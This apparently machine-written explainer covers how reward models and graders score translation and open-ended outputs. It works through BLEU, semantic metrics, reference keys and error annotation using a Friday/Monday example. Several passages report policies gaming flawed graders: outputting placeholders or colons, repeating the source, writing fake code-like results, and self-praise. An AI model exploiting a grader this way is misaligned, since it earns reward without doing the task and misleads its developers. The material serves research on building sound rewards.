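# Reward models for tasks with several correct outputs

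## How outputs can differ and still be correct, and how a grader turns them into a reward

The French sentence "La réunion a été reportée à vendredi" has more than one correct English translation. A competent judge would accept both "The meeting was put off until Friday" and "They postponed the meeting to Friday", but would reject "The meeting was put off until Monday", since *vendredi* means Friday. To train a language model on such a task, developers have to turn these judgements into a numerical score, the reward, which the training method uses to adjust the model. The same problem comes up with interpretations of a poem, short stories, and most other work where good answers vary.

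A reward model is a grader trained to produce this score. A person, a formula, or a language model with grading instructions can also be a grader. Many graders use a reference, an output that an expert wrote or approved. If the reference for the French sentence is "The meeting was put off until Friday," then "They postponed the meeting to Friday" is still a valid output, because a competent judge could accept it as correct or good for the task, even if another judge would have written something else.

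*The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (Kocmi, Macháček and Bojar, 2021) calculates that an alphabet of 29 characters allows about 10^73 strings of 50 characters. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but a single sentence can still have hundreds of thousands of good translations. For one Arabic sentence, the book gives four reference translations, all close to "or is it the result of a joint effort?", and adds other candidates such as "or does this come out of a unified effort?" Some of the added candidates are awkward, including one with "an amalgamated push". Changing just "effort" to "error" makes the translation wrong. The Monday version of the Friday sentence is also wrong because of one word. It shares six of its seven words with the reference, while the valid alternative shares only three, so a grader that only counted shared words would score the wrong translation higher.

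### Four kinds of valid difference

Two valid outputs may have the same content in different words. For example, one of the two Friday translations is passive, and the other is active with an unnamed "they". *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) lists the usual causes. A translator can work more or less literally, choose the active or the passive, and in some languages keep or drop small words such as "the" and "of". Unless tone matters, a grader should give such versions nearly equal scores.

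Translators sometimes have to choose between accuracy and fluency. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) discusses the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but drops the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) reports human ratings of accuracy and fluency, each out of 25, for three German versions of "I issued you a refund of the book". The version with the everyday verb *gab* ("gave") gets 23 for accuracy and 25 for fluency. A version with the exact verb, in a tense that Germans mostly keep for formal writing, gets 25 and 23. Both total 48, although a lawyer and a novelist would choose differently between them. The third version gets 24.3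 and 24.7, a total of 49.

The trade-off between accuracy and fluency is easy to miss in bulk data. Lim and colleagues found that the two rise together over a large collection of machine translations, presumably because weak translations tend to be weak in both. But among different translations of the same sentence, most of the correlations were negative. Flamich and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. They measure accuracy by closeness to the source or a reference, and naturalness by how closely a system's whole output resembles text that people wrote directly in the target language. The best attainable accuracy never rises as the level of naturalness rises. If natural English is the same whatever the source language, which seems reasonable, a perfectly accurate system will almost never be perfectly natural. The proof applies to a system's output as a whole, so a single sentence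 can still be both accurate and natural, such as "The meeting was put off until Friday."

A text can also support incompatible readings. The English sentence "My teacher is nice" doesn't specify the teacher's sex, but a German translator has to choose between *Lehrer* (male) and *Lehrerin* (female). Without more context, both are plausible, though they describe different people. In literature, readings can conflict over the meaning of a whole work. Many readers take Robert Frost's poem "The Road Not Taken" as praise for going one's own way. In *The Most Misread Poem in America*, the critic David Orr (2015) argues that almost everyone gets the poem wrong. Its speaker only predicts that he will one day claim to have taken the less travelled road. Yet Orr also told PBS that both common interpretations contain some truth. A grader could reasonably give a high score to an essay defending either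 reading, and a lower score to one that asserts both without noticing the conflict.

Correct outputs can also differ in ways that are a matter of taste. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin et al., 2024) uses the question "What's the best season of the year?" "Fall" and "Autumn" are the same answer, but "Summer" is a different one, and no fact determines which is better. Similarly, two readers of a short story can agree on everything the writer did and still disagree about whether they like it, so any score depends on whose taste the grader follows.

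An error differs from all of these because no competent judge could defend it from the source. Translating *vendredi* (Friday) as "Monday" is wrong whatever the judge's preferences in wording, purpose, reading or taste. The line between an error and an acceptable difference is not always so clear. If the source specifies that the teacher is female, a court translator may count "My teacher is nice" as an omission, while a subtitler would not.

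### How a score changes what a model writes

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), drawing one, and repeating. This process gives every possible output some probability. Researchers call the model being trained, viewed as this distribution, the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

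Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm in which the policy writes several outputs for the same prompt. Each output gets an "advantage", which determines how much the algorithm raises or lowers its probability. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gives the advantage as the output's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy has produced the three English versions of the Friday sentence, and that one grader accepts any valid version while another accepts only the reference, word for word.

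| Version | Reward (advantage), any valid version accepted | Reward (advantage), only the reference accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting was put off until Friday | 1 (+0.7) | 1 (+1.4) |
| They postponed the meeting to Friday | 1 (+0.7) | 0 (−0.7) |
| The meeting was put off until Monday | 0 (−1.4) | 0 (−0.7) |

The strict grader gives the valid alternative the same low reward as the mistake, so training makes the policy less likely to write either sentence. The reward is the only information the policy gets from the grader, and it doesn't show that one of the sentences has the right day.

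GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt, and Lim and colleagues found that accuracy and fluency trade off at that level. A policy that already translates well can therefore gain reward by improving whichever quality the grader weighs more heavily, at the expense of the other.

Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several answers written by a finished model. Long before the current reward models, translation researchers built metrics, which are automatic graders for comparing translation systems. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and metrics do much the same job, though the two fields rarely cite each other. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022, on the hard translation questions of a benchmark for reward models. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, against 80% for the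 much larger GPT-4o, but did clearly worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. The old metric is therefore not a general replacement, but researchers' experience with such metrics is directly relevant to reward models.

### Why a mathematics problem is easier to reward

One of Egashira and colleagues' training tasks is to compute 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can grade the policy's output by extracting the last number and comparing it with the answer key, 79.637. The program does not need to check the working, so any route to the right number earns the reward. Researchers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

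A program that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. The survey reports that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but that they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general-science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

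A grader can handle several correct answers without much difficulty if someone can list them. For prompts with a known set of valid answers, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a reward that depends on how many of the policy's candidate answers are in the set. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models with requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and countless wrong ones. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than any gap among the right ones.

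Nobody can list every correct translation of a paragraph, let alone every good short story. Code can still check parts of an open-ended task. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses code to check length limits, counts and forbidden strings. It leaves the rest, including most of what makes a story good, to written criteria and an overall score from a model.

There is some direct evidence that reward models predict human preferences less accurately when a prompt has several correct answers. Padmakumar and colleagues had three annotators estimate, for 150 pairs of answers, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. The test was small (44 and 106 pairs, respectively), used one fairly old reward model,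 and relied on guesses about what other people would prefer, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

### Rejecting a valid output, accepting a bad one

A grader can reject a valid output (a false negative) or accept a bad one (a false positive). If it randomly rejects 30% of valid outputs and accepts 10% of bad ones, valid outputs earn an average reward of 0.7 and bad ones 0.1. The difference is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. Gupta and Joshi report that such random errors mostly slow learning. But real graders' errors follow patterns, which a policy can learn.

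When a grader rejects a correct output, the policy learns to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. Such rejections are common. In one audit in the survey, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Egashira and colleagues deliberately built a checker that rejected correct arithmetic answers in English, and Gupta and Joshi report that the policy switched to answering in Chinese. In most of these arithmetic experiments, wrongful rejections mainly slowed training, because the policy found another way to present the same number and ended up about as accurate as with a faultless checker.

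Losing a phrasing matters more in translation than in arithmetic. A sum has the same answer in any language or layout, but a translation's wording is part of the output. A policy that stops producing "They postponed the meeting to Friday" has therefore lost a valid output, and enough such losses leave it with a single style (diversity loss).

When a grader wrongly accepts a bad output, the policy learns to produce it. Language models acting as judges have approved responses that consisted only of a colon. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found a similar problem in translation. They used the reference-free version of MetricX, a learned metric, which scores a translation from −25 (worst) to 0 (best) using only the source and the translation. For a sentence about USA Gymnastics that should have been translated into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English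 restatement −3.08, both near the top of the scale. In some language directions, models trained on such scores simply repeated the source sentence. To fix this, they gave −25 to any output in the wrong language and added a score for how well the words of the source and translation match up.

In the arithmetic experiments too, accepting wrong outputs did more damage than rejecting correct ones. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", the policy started writing code-like text with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

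### Agreement beyond chance

Checking whether a grader has made a mistake requires judges, who disagree with each other. The raw percentage of agreement overstates their reliability, because two people tossing coins would also agree about half the time. Chance-corrected agreement adjusts for the matches expected from luck alone.

Suppose two judges go through 100 translations and decide whether each is acceptable. Each says yes to 50, and they agree on 70. Had they answered independently, both would say yes on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the items and both no on another 25%, so luck alone would bring 50 agreements. The judges have 20 more than that, out of a possible 50 more. The usual measure, kappa, is this ratio:

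kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. A related measure, alpha, also works for larger panels, and its 0 and 1 mean the same things. Kappa depends heavily on how often the judges say yes. If each accepts 80 of the 100 translations and they still agree on 70, kappa drops to about 0.06, because they would be expected to agree on 68 by chance. This matters for strong language models because most of their translations are acceptable.

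Kappa measures disagreement but not its cause. The 30 disputed translations may contain errors that one judge missed, in which case clearer instructions or more time would help. Or the judges may weigh accuracy against fluency differently, or read an ambiguous sentence in two ways. In those cases both judges can be right, and a grader trained only on the majority verdict will reject outputs that a competent judge would accept.

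### Five ways to build the grader

Developers often combine grading methods. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an open translation model that Google trained with five graders: MetricX, a model that marks errors, a word-overlap formula, a judge of naturalness and a general reward model. The largest version's MetricX score improved from 4.04 to 3.09 (lower is better here), which is unsurprising because the training optimized for that metric. But professional translators who marked errors by hand in ten language pairs found the model better than the one it started from in seven pairs, about equal in two, and worse from Japanese into English, where it got more names wrong.

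A grader can score an output by how closely it matches one or more expert answers. Error annotation doesn't compare the output to an expert answer, but deducts points for each faulty span, with larger deductions for more serious errors. Judges can also choose the better of two outputs, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for pairwise choices, turns many such choices into scores. A rubric breaks quality into written criteria that a grader applies one by one. When qualified judges disagree, a grader can reflect the disagreement in the reward, for instance by predicting what share of them would accept the output.

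## Grading against an expert's answer, or against several

A grader that can't read French can't choose between the translations "The meeting was put off until Friday" and "The meeting was put off until Monday", since both are good English. With a professional translator's version to compare them to, the choice is easy. The best argument for references is that the expert does the difficult part once, and the grader then only has to compare, for as many outputs as the training needs. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, argue that comparing an answer with a reference is usually easier than judging it without one, which they consider as hard as finding the first mistake in it.

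A reference can supply facts even to a grader that has none of its own. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reference, from a language model, put it at 6.1 billion. One response gave the same figure and another gave 6.955 billion. BLEU, a formula that only counts shared words and phrases, scored the correct response 0.18 and the wrong one 0.10, partly because the correct response's "6.1" matched the reference.

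References also make it harder to earn reward by sounding good. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models using a reward model trained on people's preferences. The share of responses that praised themselves, for instance as "comprehensive", rose by 11 percentage points, and by 22 in models that reasoned before answering. Such a phrase doesn't raise a BLEU score unless the reference has it too. Chang and colleagues also found BLEU up to 48 times as fast as a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

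All of this depends on the comparison. The grader has to recognize a valid output that doesn't look like the reference.

### Counting shared words and phrases

Researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 to compare translation systems. It takes the words of an output and works out what fraction of them also occur in the reference. It then does the same for the output's sequences of two, three and four words (n-grams), which gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. BLEU also "clips" the counts, so a word earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference. "Friday Friday Friday" therefore has a precision of 1/3, where plain counting would give it 3/3. With the usual equal weights, the score is

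BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c and r are the numbers of words in the output and the reference. Without it, a policy could score well by outputting only a few words that are likely to match. The output "The meeting" has perfect precision for single words and word pairs, but its brevity penalty against a seven-word reference is 0.08.

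The table applies the formula to the Friday sentence, ignoring capital letters. The single reference is "The meeting was put off until Friday", and the second is "They postponed the meeting until Friday". With several references, BLEU counts a sequence as matched if any of them contains it, and takes r from the reference closest in length.

| Output | References | Words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
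|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They postponed the meeting to Friday (valid) | one | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| The meeting was put off until Monday (wrong) | one | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.81 |
| They postponed the meeting to Friday (valid) | two | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.54 |
| The meeting was put off until Monday (wrong) | two | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.81 |

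With one reference, the valid version scores zero, because a single precision of zero makes the whole product zero. Many programs, including the one Chang and colleagues used, avoid this by adding a small amount ("smoothing"), but the Monday version still scores much higher. BLEU weights every word equally, so "Friday" counts no more than "was". The second reference uses the same verb as the valid version and differs from it by one small word, but the wrong sentence still scores higher. A third reference with exactly the words "They postponed the meeting to Friday" would raise the valid version's score to 1, but someone would have had to think of that wording.

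BLEU is a worse reward than the previous section's strict grader, which accepted only the reference. Suppose the policy produces the reference sentence, the valid alternative and the Monday version, and GRPO turns their BLEU scores into advantages. With one reference, the advantages are +0.9, −1.4 and +0.5, so training would make the valid alternative less likely and the Monday version, which has the wrong day, more likely. With two references, the Monday version still gets a small positive advantage of +0.1, while the valid alternative gets −1.3.

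BLEU was meant for scoring whole test sets, where such accidents partly cancel out over thousands of sentences, but a reward has to be accurate for individual outputs.

### Comparing meanings

BERTScore compares words by meaning. A language model turns each word of the output and the reference into a list of numbers (an embedding) that depends on the surrounding sentence, so words with similar uses get similar numbers. The metric pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities. "Postponed" can therefore earn credit for its similarity to "put off". But "Monday" and "Friday" also occur in very similar sentences, so their embeddings tend to be close too. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, note that BERTScore agreed with human judges better than word overlap did, but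 has become less reliable on newer datasets and models.

A language model can also read the reference and the output together and decide whether they agree. This should work well for the Friday sentence, because "postponed to Friday" means the same as "put off until Friday", and Monday is a different day. In the 2026 version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su and colleagues test such graders on college exam questions in 48 subjects, including medicine, law and literature. The grader sees the question, the expert's answer and the last line of the model's response, and replies 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Two graders, GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, agreed with each other with a kappa above 0.87 on these questions and above 0.85 on school mathematics. Su and colleagues count a kappa above 0.81 as almost perfect agreement. They also checked 500 verdicts against human annotators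 and found strong agreement.

A grader's reply can provide more information than a yes or no. Su and colleagues use a soft reward, which is the probability the grader gives to the token "1" divided by the total it gives to "1" and "0". If the grader gives 0.6 to "1" and 0.2 to "0", the reward is 0.75. A 7-billion-parameter policy started at 15.0% correct and reached 24.2% when trained with an exact-match rule. With a small trained grader, it reached 27.3% on yes-or-no rewards and 31.2% on soft ones. A language model with the same references also marked the final test, so the policy was tested by a grader much like the one used in training.

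The high kappa is good evidence that language models can apply an answer key consistently. It is weaker evidence about tasks with several correct answers, because Su and colleagues took multiple-choice questions and removed the options, so each question had one right answer by design. If a key is too narrow, two graders who follow it will reject the same valid answers and still agree perfectly.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does not use a separate grader. The policy reasons about a question and then answers it. Yu, Ji and colleagues replace that answer with the expert's reference answer and compute the probability the policy assigns to each of its tokens, given the reasoning. The reward is the average of these probabilities, since good reasoning should make the expert's answer likely.

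Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of the whole reference, but the product is very sensitive to single words, such as a synonym the policy wouldn't have chosen. Yu and colleagues compare the sequences (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The product of the second is five times that of the first, while the average only rises from 0.54 to 0.55. When they trained on the likelihood of the whole sequence, the policy scored 33.5 on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, compared with 55.4 when they trained on the average. Because some references are easy to guess without any reasoning, Yu and colleagues also subtract the average probability the reference has when the policy skips the reasoning, and set negative results to zero.

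Yu and colleagues measured how often each grader scored a correct response above an incorrect one, using responses that people had labelled (0.5 would be chance). On general questions, fixed rules scored 0.61 and a trained grader 0.69. The probability reward did at least 20% better than the trained grader. Training with the probability reward brought a modest gain, with the resulting model averaging 56.1 on four general tests, against 54.8 for a rival model trained with that grader and 54.7 for training with rules.

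In translation, this method can penalize a harmless choice of wording as much as a factual error, because it scores only how well the reasoning leads to the reference, not the sentence the policy wrote. Suppose the reference is "The meeting was put off until Friday" and each of its seven words is one token. Reasoning that mistakes the day might lower the probability of "Friday" from 0.9 to 0.1, which reduces the reward by 0.8/7, or about 0.11. Reasoning that plans a sentence starting with "They" might lower the probability of "The" by the same amount, and so reduce the reward equally.

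### Adding more answers to the key

Adding references can widen a narrow key, but Chang and colleagues found that the quality of a reference mattered more than the number of references. They used 889 prompts for which users of a chatbot website had compared two responses. With five references, all written by language models, BLEU agreed with the users' choices 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 27 billion parameters agreed 77.6% of the time (75.6% elsewhere in the paper), and always choosing the longer response matched the users 65.1% of the time. A single reference from one of the best models already gave BLEU more than 72%, so the other four added about two points at most. When a very small model wrote the reference, agreement fell to 60.9%, below the rule of choosing the longer response. BLEU also did worse when the reference was much longer or shorter than the responses.

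More references can also create new mistakes, because BLEU lets an output take its matches from different ones. For example, "They postponed the meeting was put off until Friday" joins parts of two translations. It scores 0.73 against the single reference but 0.96 against both, because only one of its four-word sequences is missing from both references. That puts it above the Monday version and far above the valid one.

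Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, took the idea of many references much further with a tool that lets annotators encode the correct translations of a sentence as a compact network of choices. For the Friday sentence, one branch could start with "The meeting", continue with "was" or "has been", then "postponed", "put off" or "pushed back", then "to" or "until", and end with "Friday". This branch already gives 12 translations, and another could hold the active versions. The number grows very quickly with length, and twenty independent choices between three options give about 3.5 billion combinations. Dreyer and Marcu found that ordinary sentences have billions of translations, many more than the hundreds of thousands mentioned earlier.

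Their metric counts the edits that separate an output from the nearest translation in the network. "They postponed the meeting to Friday" would need none if the annotators had included it, and the Monday version would need one, so this metric would rank the two correctly. On data from a public evaluation of translation systems, it estimated accuracy better than the alternatives they tried. But people have to build a network for every sentence, which is a lot of work for a test set and hardly feasible for the tens of thousands of prompts in a training run. Even a network with billions of translations leaves some out. A freer version that no annotator thought of, such as "Friday is the new date for the meeting", would need several edits and rank below the Monday version.

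Paraphrasing an existing reference is cheaper. A human paraphraser doesn't need to know the source language, and a language model can write paraphrases for almost nothing, though someone should check that it hasn't changed the meaning. But paraphrases are based on the reference, not the source. If a German translator uses *Lehrerin* (a female teacher) in translating "My teacher is nice", every faithful paraphrase will also make the teacher female, and the equally valid *Lehrer* will still look like a mistake. A hundred paraphrases of an essay on "The Road Not Taken" will all contain the same reading of the poem. Covering the other reading takes a second expert, or at least a second essay.

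Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, take the opposite approach and make the answer key smaller. A language model lists the points that a good answer should cover, then picks short keywords for each point from the reference, which together make up about 15% of the reference's text. For each point, the grader finds the longest series of keywords that occurs in the same order in the output and the reference, and divides its length by the number of keywords in whichever text has more. The content reward is the average over all points. If there are several references (they use three), the grader uses the best match for each point. The language model also writes small programs that check style, such as length and layout, and the final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

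If the keywords for the Friday sentence are "meeting" and "Friday", the valid alternative gets full marks for content and the Monday version gets half, as they should. But "The meeting on Friday was cancelled" also gets full marks. Adding "put off" to the keywords would catch that error but would also penalize "postponed". The result depends on whether the language model picks words that any correct answer must contain.

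### What references do as rewards

Chang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, using BLEU as the reward. They trained on the 5,000 prompts, out of 50,000, where the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Most of the prompts involved writing. People wrote slightly under half of the references for the 50,000 prompts, and language models wrote the rest. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 10,000 prompts and references from GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, both groups also trained with a preference-based reward model and with fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the references. The table gives average scores on instruction-following tests. The two groups used different tests, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

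| Study and starting model | Before training | Imitating the references | BLEU reward | Keyword and style reward | Preference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | – | 45.9 |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | – | 36.2 |
| Chang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | – | 31.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.6 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 39.8 | 37.3 |
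| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 26.7 | 23.8 | 31.1 | 28.8 |

BLEU does much better here than the Friday example suggests. Random rewards produced almost no improvement in either study, so the models learned something from the overlap. Longer answers probably help, because a response of several hundred words gives BLEU many chances to match the right names, numbers and headings. Chang and colleagues also found the BLEU-trained 7B model more factual than the preference-trained one on two of three question sets. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote which response. One judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. Where both had a preference, their agreement had a kappa of 0.34.

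Still, imitation beats the BLEU reward in three of the five rows, and it needs no grader. Jiang and colleagues' keyword reward beats every other method in their two rows, including RLPR, which averaged 36.7 with the larger model. Their references came from a language model, so the result is only weak evidence about experts' answers. But it suggests that rewarding only the important parts of a reference works better than rewarding every word.

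Chang and colleagues worried that using a single reference might harm creative writing, where many responses are valid. They conclude that it didn't, because the BLEU-trained 7B model scored 66.7 on the creative tasks of one test and the preference-trained one scored 67.2. But the test grades one response per prompt, so a policy that wrote every story in the same style could score just as well. The scores therefore don't rule out a loss of diversity.

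Li and colleagues got much worse results from rewarding models for matching references. They trained two small models that could already follow instructions, and had GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 to 5. Before training, 53% of the larger model's responses got at least a 4. This fell to 48% after training with BERTScore as the reward, and to 41% with ROUGE-L, which rewards the longest series of words shared in the same order. The smaller model dropped from 39% to under 10% with either metric. The cause was probably the references, which came from Reddit answers, an older OpenAI model and documents such as Wikipedia articles. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models directly on them, only about 14% of responses got at least a 4. The models could apparently already write better answers than the references, so rewarding them for matching the references made their answers worse. Chang and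 colleagues, who found that BERTScore could work about as well as BLEU, had started from models with little or no training in following instructions.

A grader that has learned what a good answer looks like can use a reference without treating it as the best possible answer. Li and colleagues trained a small grader on 19,000 rated answers to predict an output's quality rating from the output and a reference. Of the two models trained with this reward, the larger got a rating of at least 4 on 71% of its responses and the smaller on 65%. These results were about the same as with a reward model 20 times the grader's size that used no reference.

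Bhaskar and colleagues report BLEU's largest loss. They compared their own models with the published BLEUBERI models on three chat tests and one of creative writing. With Llama-3.1-8B, their model averaged 24.0 and BLEUBERI 11.6, a lead they describe as roughly 13 points. But their model also reasoned before it answered. Without reasoning, a version trained on the same preference-based reward averaged 19.3, which cuts the lead by over a third. With Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 35.3 with reasoning and 30.3 without, against 19.7 for BLEUBERI. Bhaskar and colleagues also used different training prompts and allowed responses of up to 4,096 tokens, while BLEUBERI's limit was 512. The comparisons in the table above isolate the reward better, and in those the preference reward's lead over BLEU ranges from about −1 to +6 points.

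### When a correct answer is missing details in the key

A language model that compares meanings can still require too close a match to the reference. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from medicine. Asked "What is the medical definition of a leiomyoma?", the policy correctly answered "a benign neoplasm composed of smooth muscle cells". The reference also said where these tumours usually occur, that they are non-cancerous and grow slowly, and that they may or may not cause symptoms. The grader called the answer accurate but marked it wrong for omitting these points, even though "benign" already means non-cancerous.

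The grader followed its instructions, which were to accept an answer only if it contained all the key points of the reference, and to answer "No" when in doubt. It had no way to distinguish the points the question required from those the expert had added to be helpful. A policy trained on these grades would learn to pad its definitions with whatever an expert might mention. Adding references doesn't help if the answer must still contain every point from one of them, unless one is as short as the answer. To solve this, Chen and colleagues have a language model sort the points into essential and optional ones, which turns the reference into a rubric.

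Chen and colleagues also give an example of the opposite error. The question was what a low haemoglobin level might indicate. The policy's answer was iron deficiency anaemia, a lack of vitamin B12 or folate, and bone marrow disorders. The reference answer was anaemia, blood loss, chronic diseases and haemolysis (the breakdown of red blood cells). The grader accepted the policy's answer, which they count as a mistake because it included only one of the four conditions in the reference. Yet every condition in the policy's answer can lower haemoglobin, and the question didn't require a complete list. A competent doctor could well accept the answer, so the grader may have been right because the reference was too narrow.

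Other verdicts were clearly wrong. In early experiments, the policy sometimes left an unfilled placeholder instead of a final answer. The grader, which had been given the reference, attributed the reference's content to the policy in its explanation and accepted the answer. The policy soon produced almost nothing but placeholders. Chen and colleagues then told the grader to check that there was a real answer, but training on its verdicts alone still made the policy worse. Its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 47.5 to 42.7, and on an open-ended version of the same questions from 16.3 to 9.8. A reference makes it harder for an answer to be accepted just because it sounds good, but only if the grader compares the reference with what the policy wrote.

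## Marking errors instead of matching an answer

One translator might write "The meeting was put off until Friday" and another "They postponed the meeting to Friday", but both will object to the word "Monday" in "The meeting was put off until Monday". Error annotation relies on the fact that judges who would write different versions may still agree on what is wrong with a given one. A grader can therefore subtract points for faults and treat all faultless versions as equal, without an answer key that outputs must match.

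In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) argue that any score already depends on the faults a judge noticed, even if the judge never lists them. Listing them lets developers weight the same faults differently for different uses. A law firm could double the penalty for inaccuracy, and a publisher could double the penalty for clumsy style, without anyone rereading the translations.

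### From marked words to a score

The framework MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) came out of European research projects in the 2010s. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a professional translator reads the translation alongside the source, within the whole document, and highlights each faulty stretch of words, or span. The translator then gives the span a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. A major error could mislead the reader, as "Monday" would. A minor error is noticeable but wouldn't confuse anyone. There is also a "neutral" level for wording that the translator dislikes but doesn't consider wrong, and this costs nothing. The usual penalty is

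penalty = 5 × (number of major errors) + 1 × (number of minor errors)

A minor punctuation error adds a penalty of only 0.1. A segment (one or a few sentences) that is too garbled to annotate gets 25, the same as five major errors, the most a translator may mark. If several translators mark the same segment, the score is the average of their penalties. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between translation systems.

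*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a quicker protocol, ESA. Annotators mark spans as minor or major errors, without categorizing them, and then give the segment an overall score from 0 to 100. In the annotator tutorial, a correct translation of a German sentence about a dog running outside scores 100. Writing "walked" instead of "ran" is a minor error that lowers the score to 80, and writing "stayed inside" is a major error that lowers it to 20.

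In a test on English-to-German translations, ESA took about 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM, and didn't require annotators with MQM training. Each protocol ranked 94.9% of the pairs of systems in the same order as an earlier expert evaluation with MQM. Kocmi and colleagues also looked for the penalties that best matched the annotators' own overall scores. The best penalty for a major error was 4.8 times the penalty for a minor one, close to the ratio of 5 that Freitag and colleagues had chosen for other reasons.

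The table shows scores for the Friday sentence under both protocols, with one misspelled version added. The ESA scores follow the tutorial's examples. The last column shows the GRPO advantages if the reward is the negative of the MQM penalty.

| Output | Marked error | MQM penalty | ESA score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting was put off until Friday | none | 0 | 100 | +0.7 |
| They postponed the meeting to Friday | none | 0 | 100 | +0.7 |
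| The meeting was put of until Friday | "of" (minor) | 1 | 80 | +0.2 |
| The meeting was put off until Monday | "Monday" (major) | 5 | 20 | −1.7 |

The two correct versions tie, and the Monday version, which BLEU scored higher than the second correct version, comes last. If all four outputs had no errors, they would get the same reward and this prompt wouldn't push the policy towards any of them, which is what a developer worried about diversity loss would want.

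One weakness is that penalties add up with length. Kocmi and colleagues point out that repeating a text, errors included, doubles its penalty. This matters little when GRPO compares translations of the same sentence, which are all about equally long. But a policy that writes stories could reduce its penalties just by writing shorter ones.

### Expert marks and crowd scores

Freitag and colleagues compared error marking with the simpler scores researchers used at the time. Their translations came from the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly evaluation of translation systems, and covered 1,418 segments from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. They chose ten sets of translations for each language pair. People produced three of the English-to-German sets and two of the Chinese-to-English sets. Three professional translators from a pool of six marked the errors in each segment. Other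 professionals and a separate group of crowd workers rated the same translations from 0 to 6.

Linguists made one of the German sets by rewording an existing translation as much as they could, with different synonyms and sentence structures. The table shows how the three human versions and the best machine translation ranked among the ten translations.

| German version | Average MQM penalty | Rank by MQM | Rank by professionals' 0–6 scores | Rank by crowd's 0–6 scores | Official WMT rank |
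|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human translation A | 0.91 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reworded human translation | 1.41 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Best machine translation | 2.02 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

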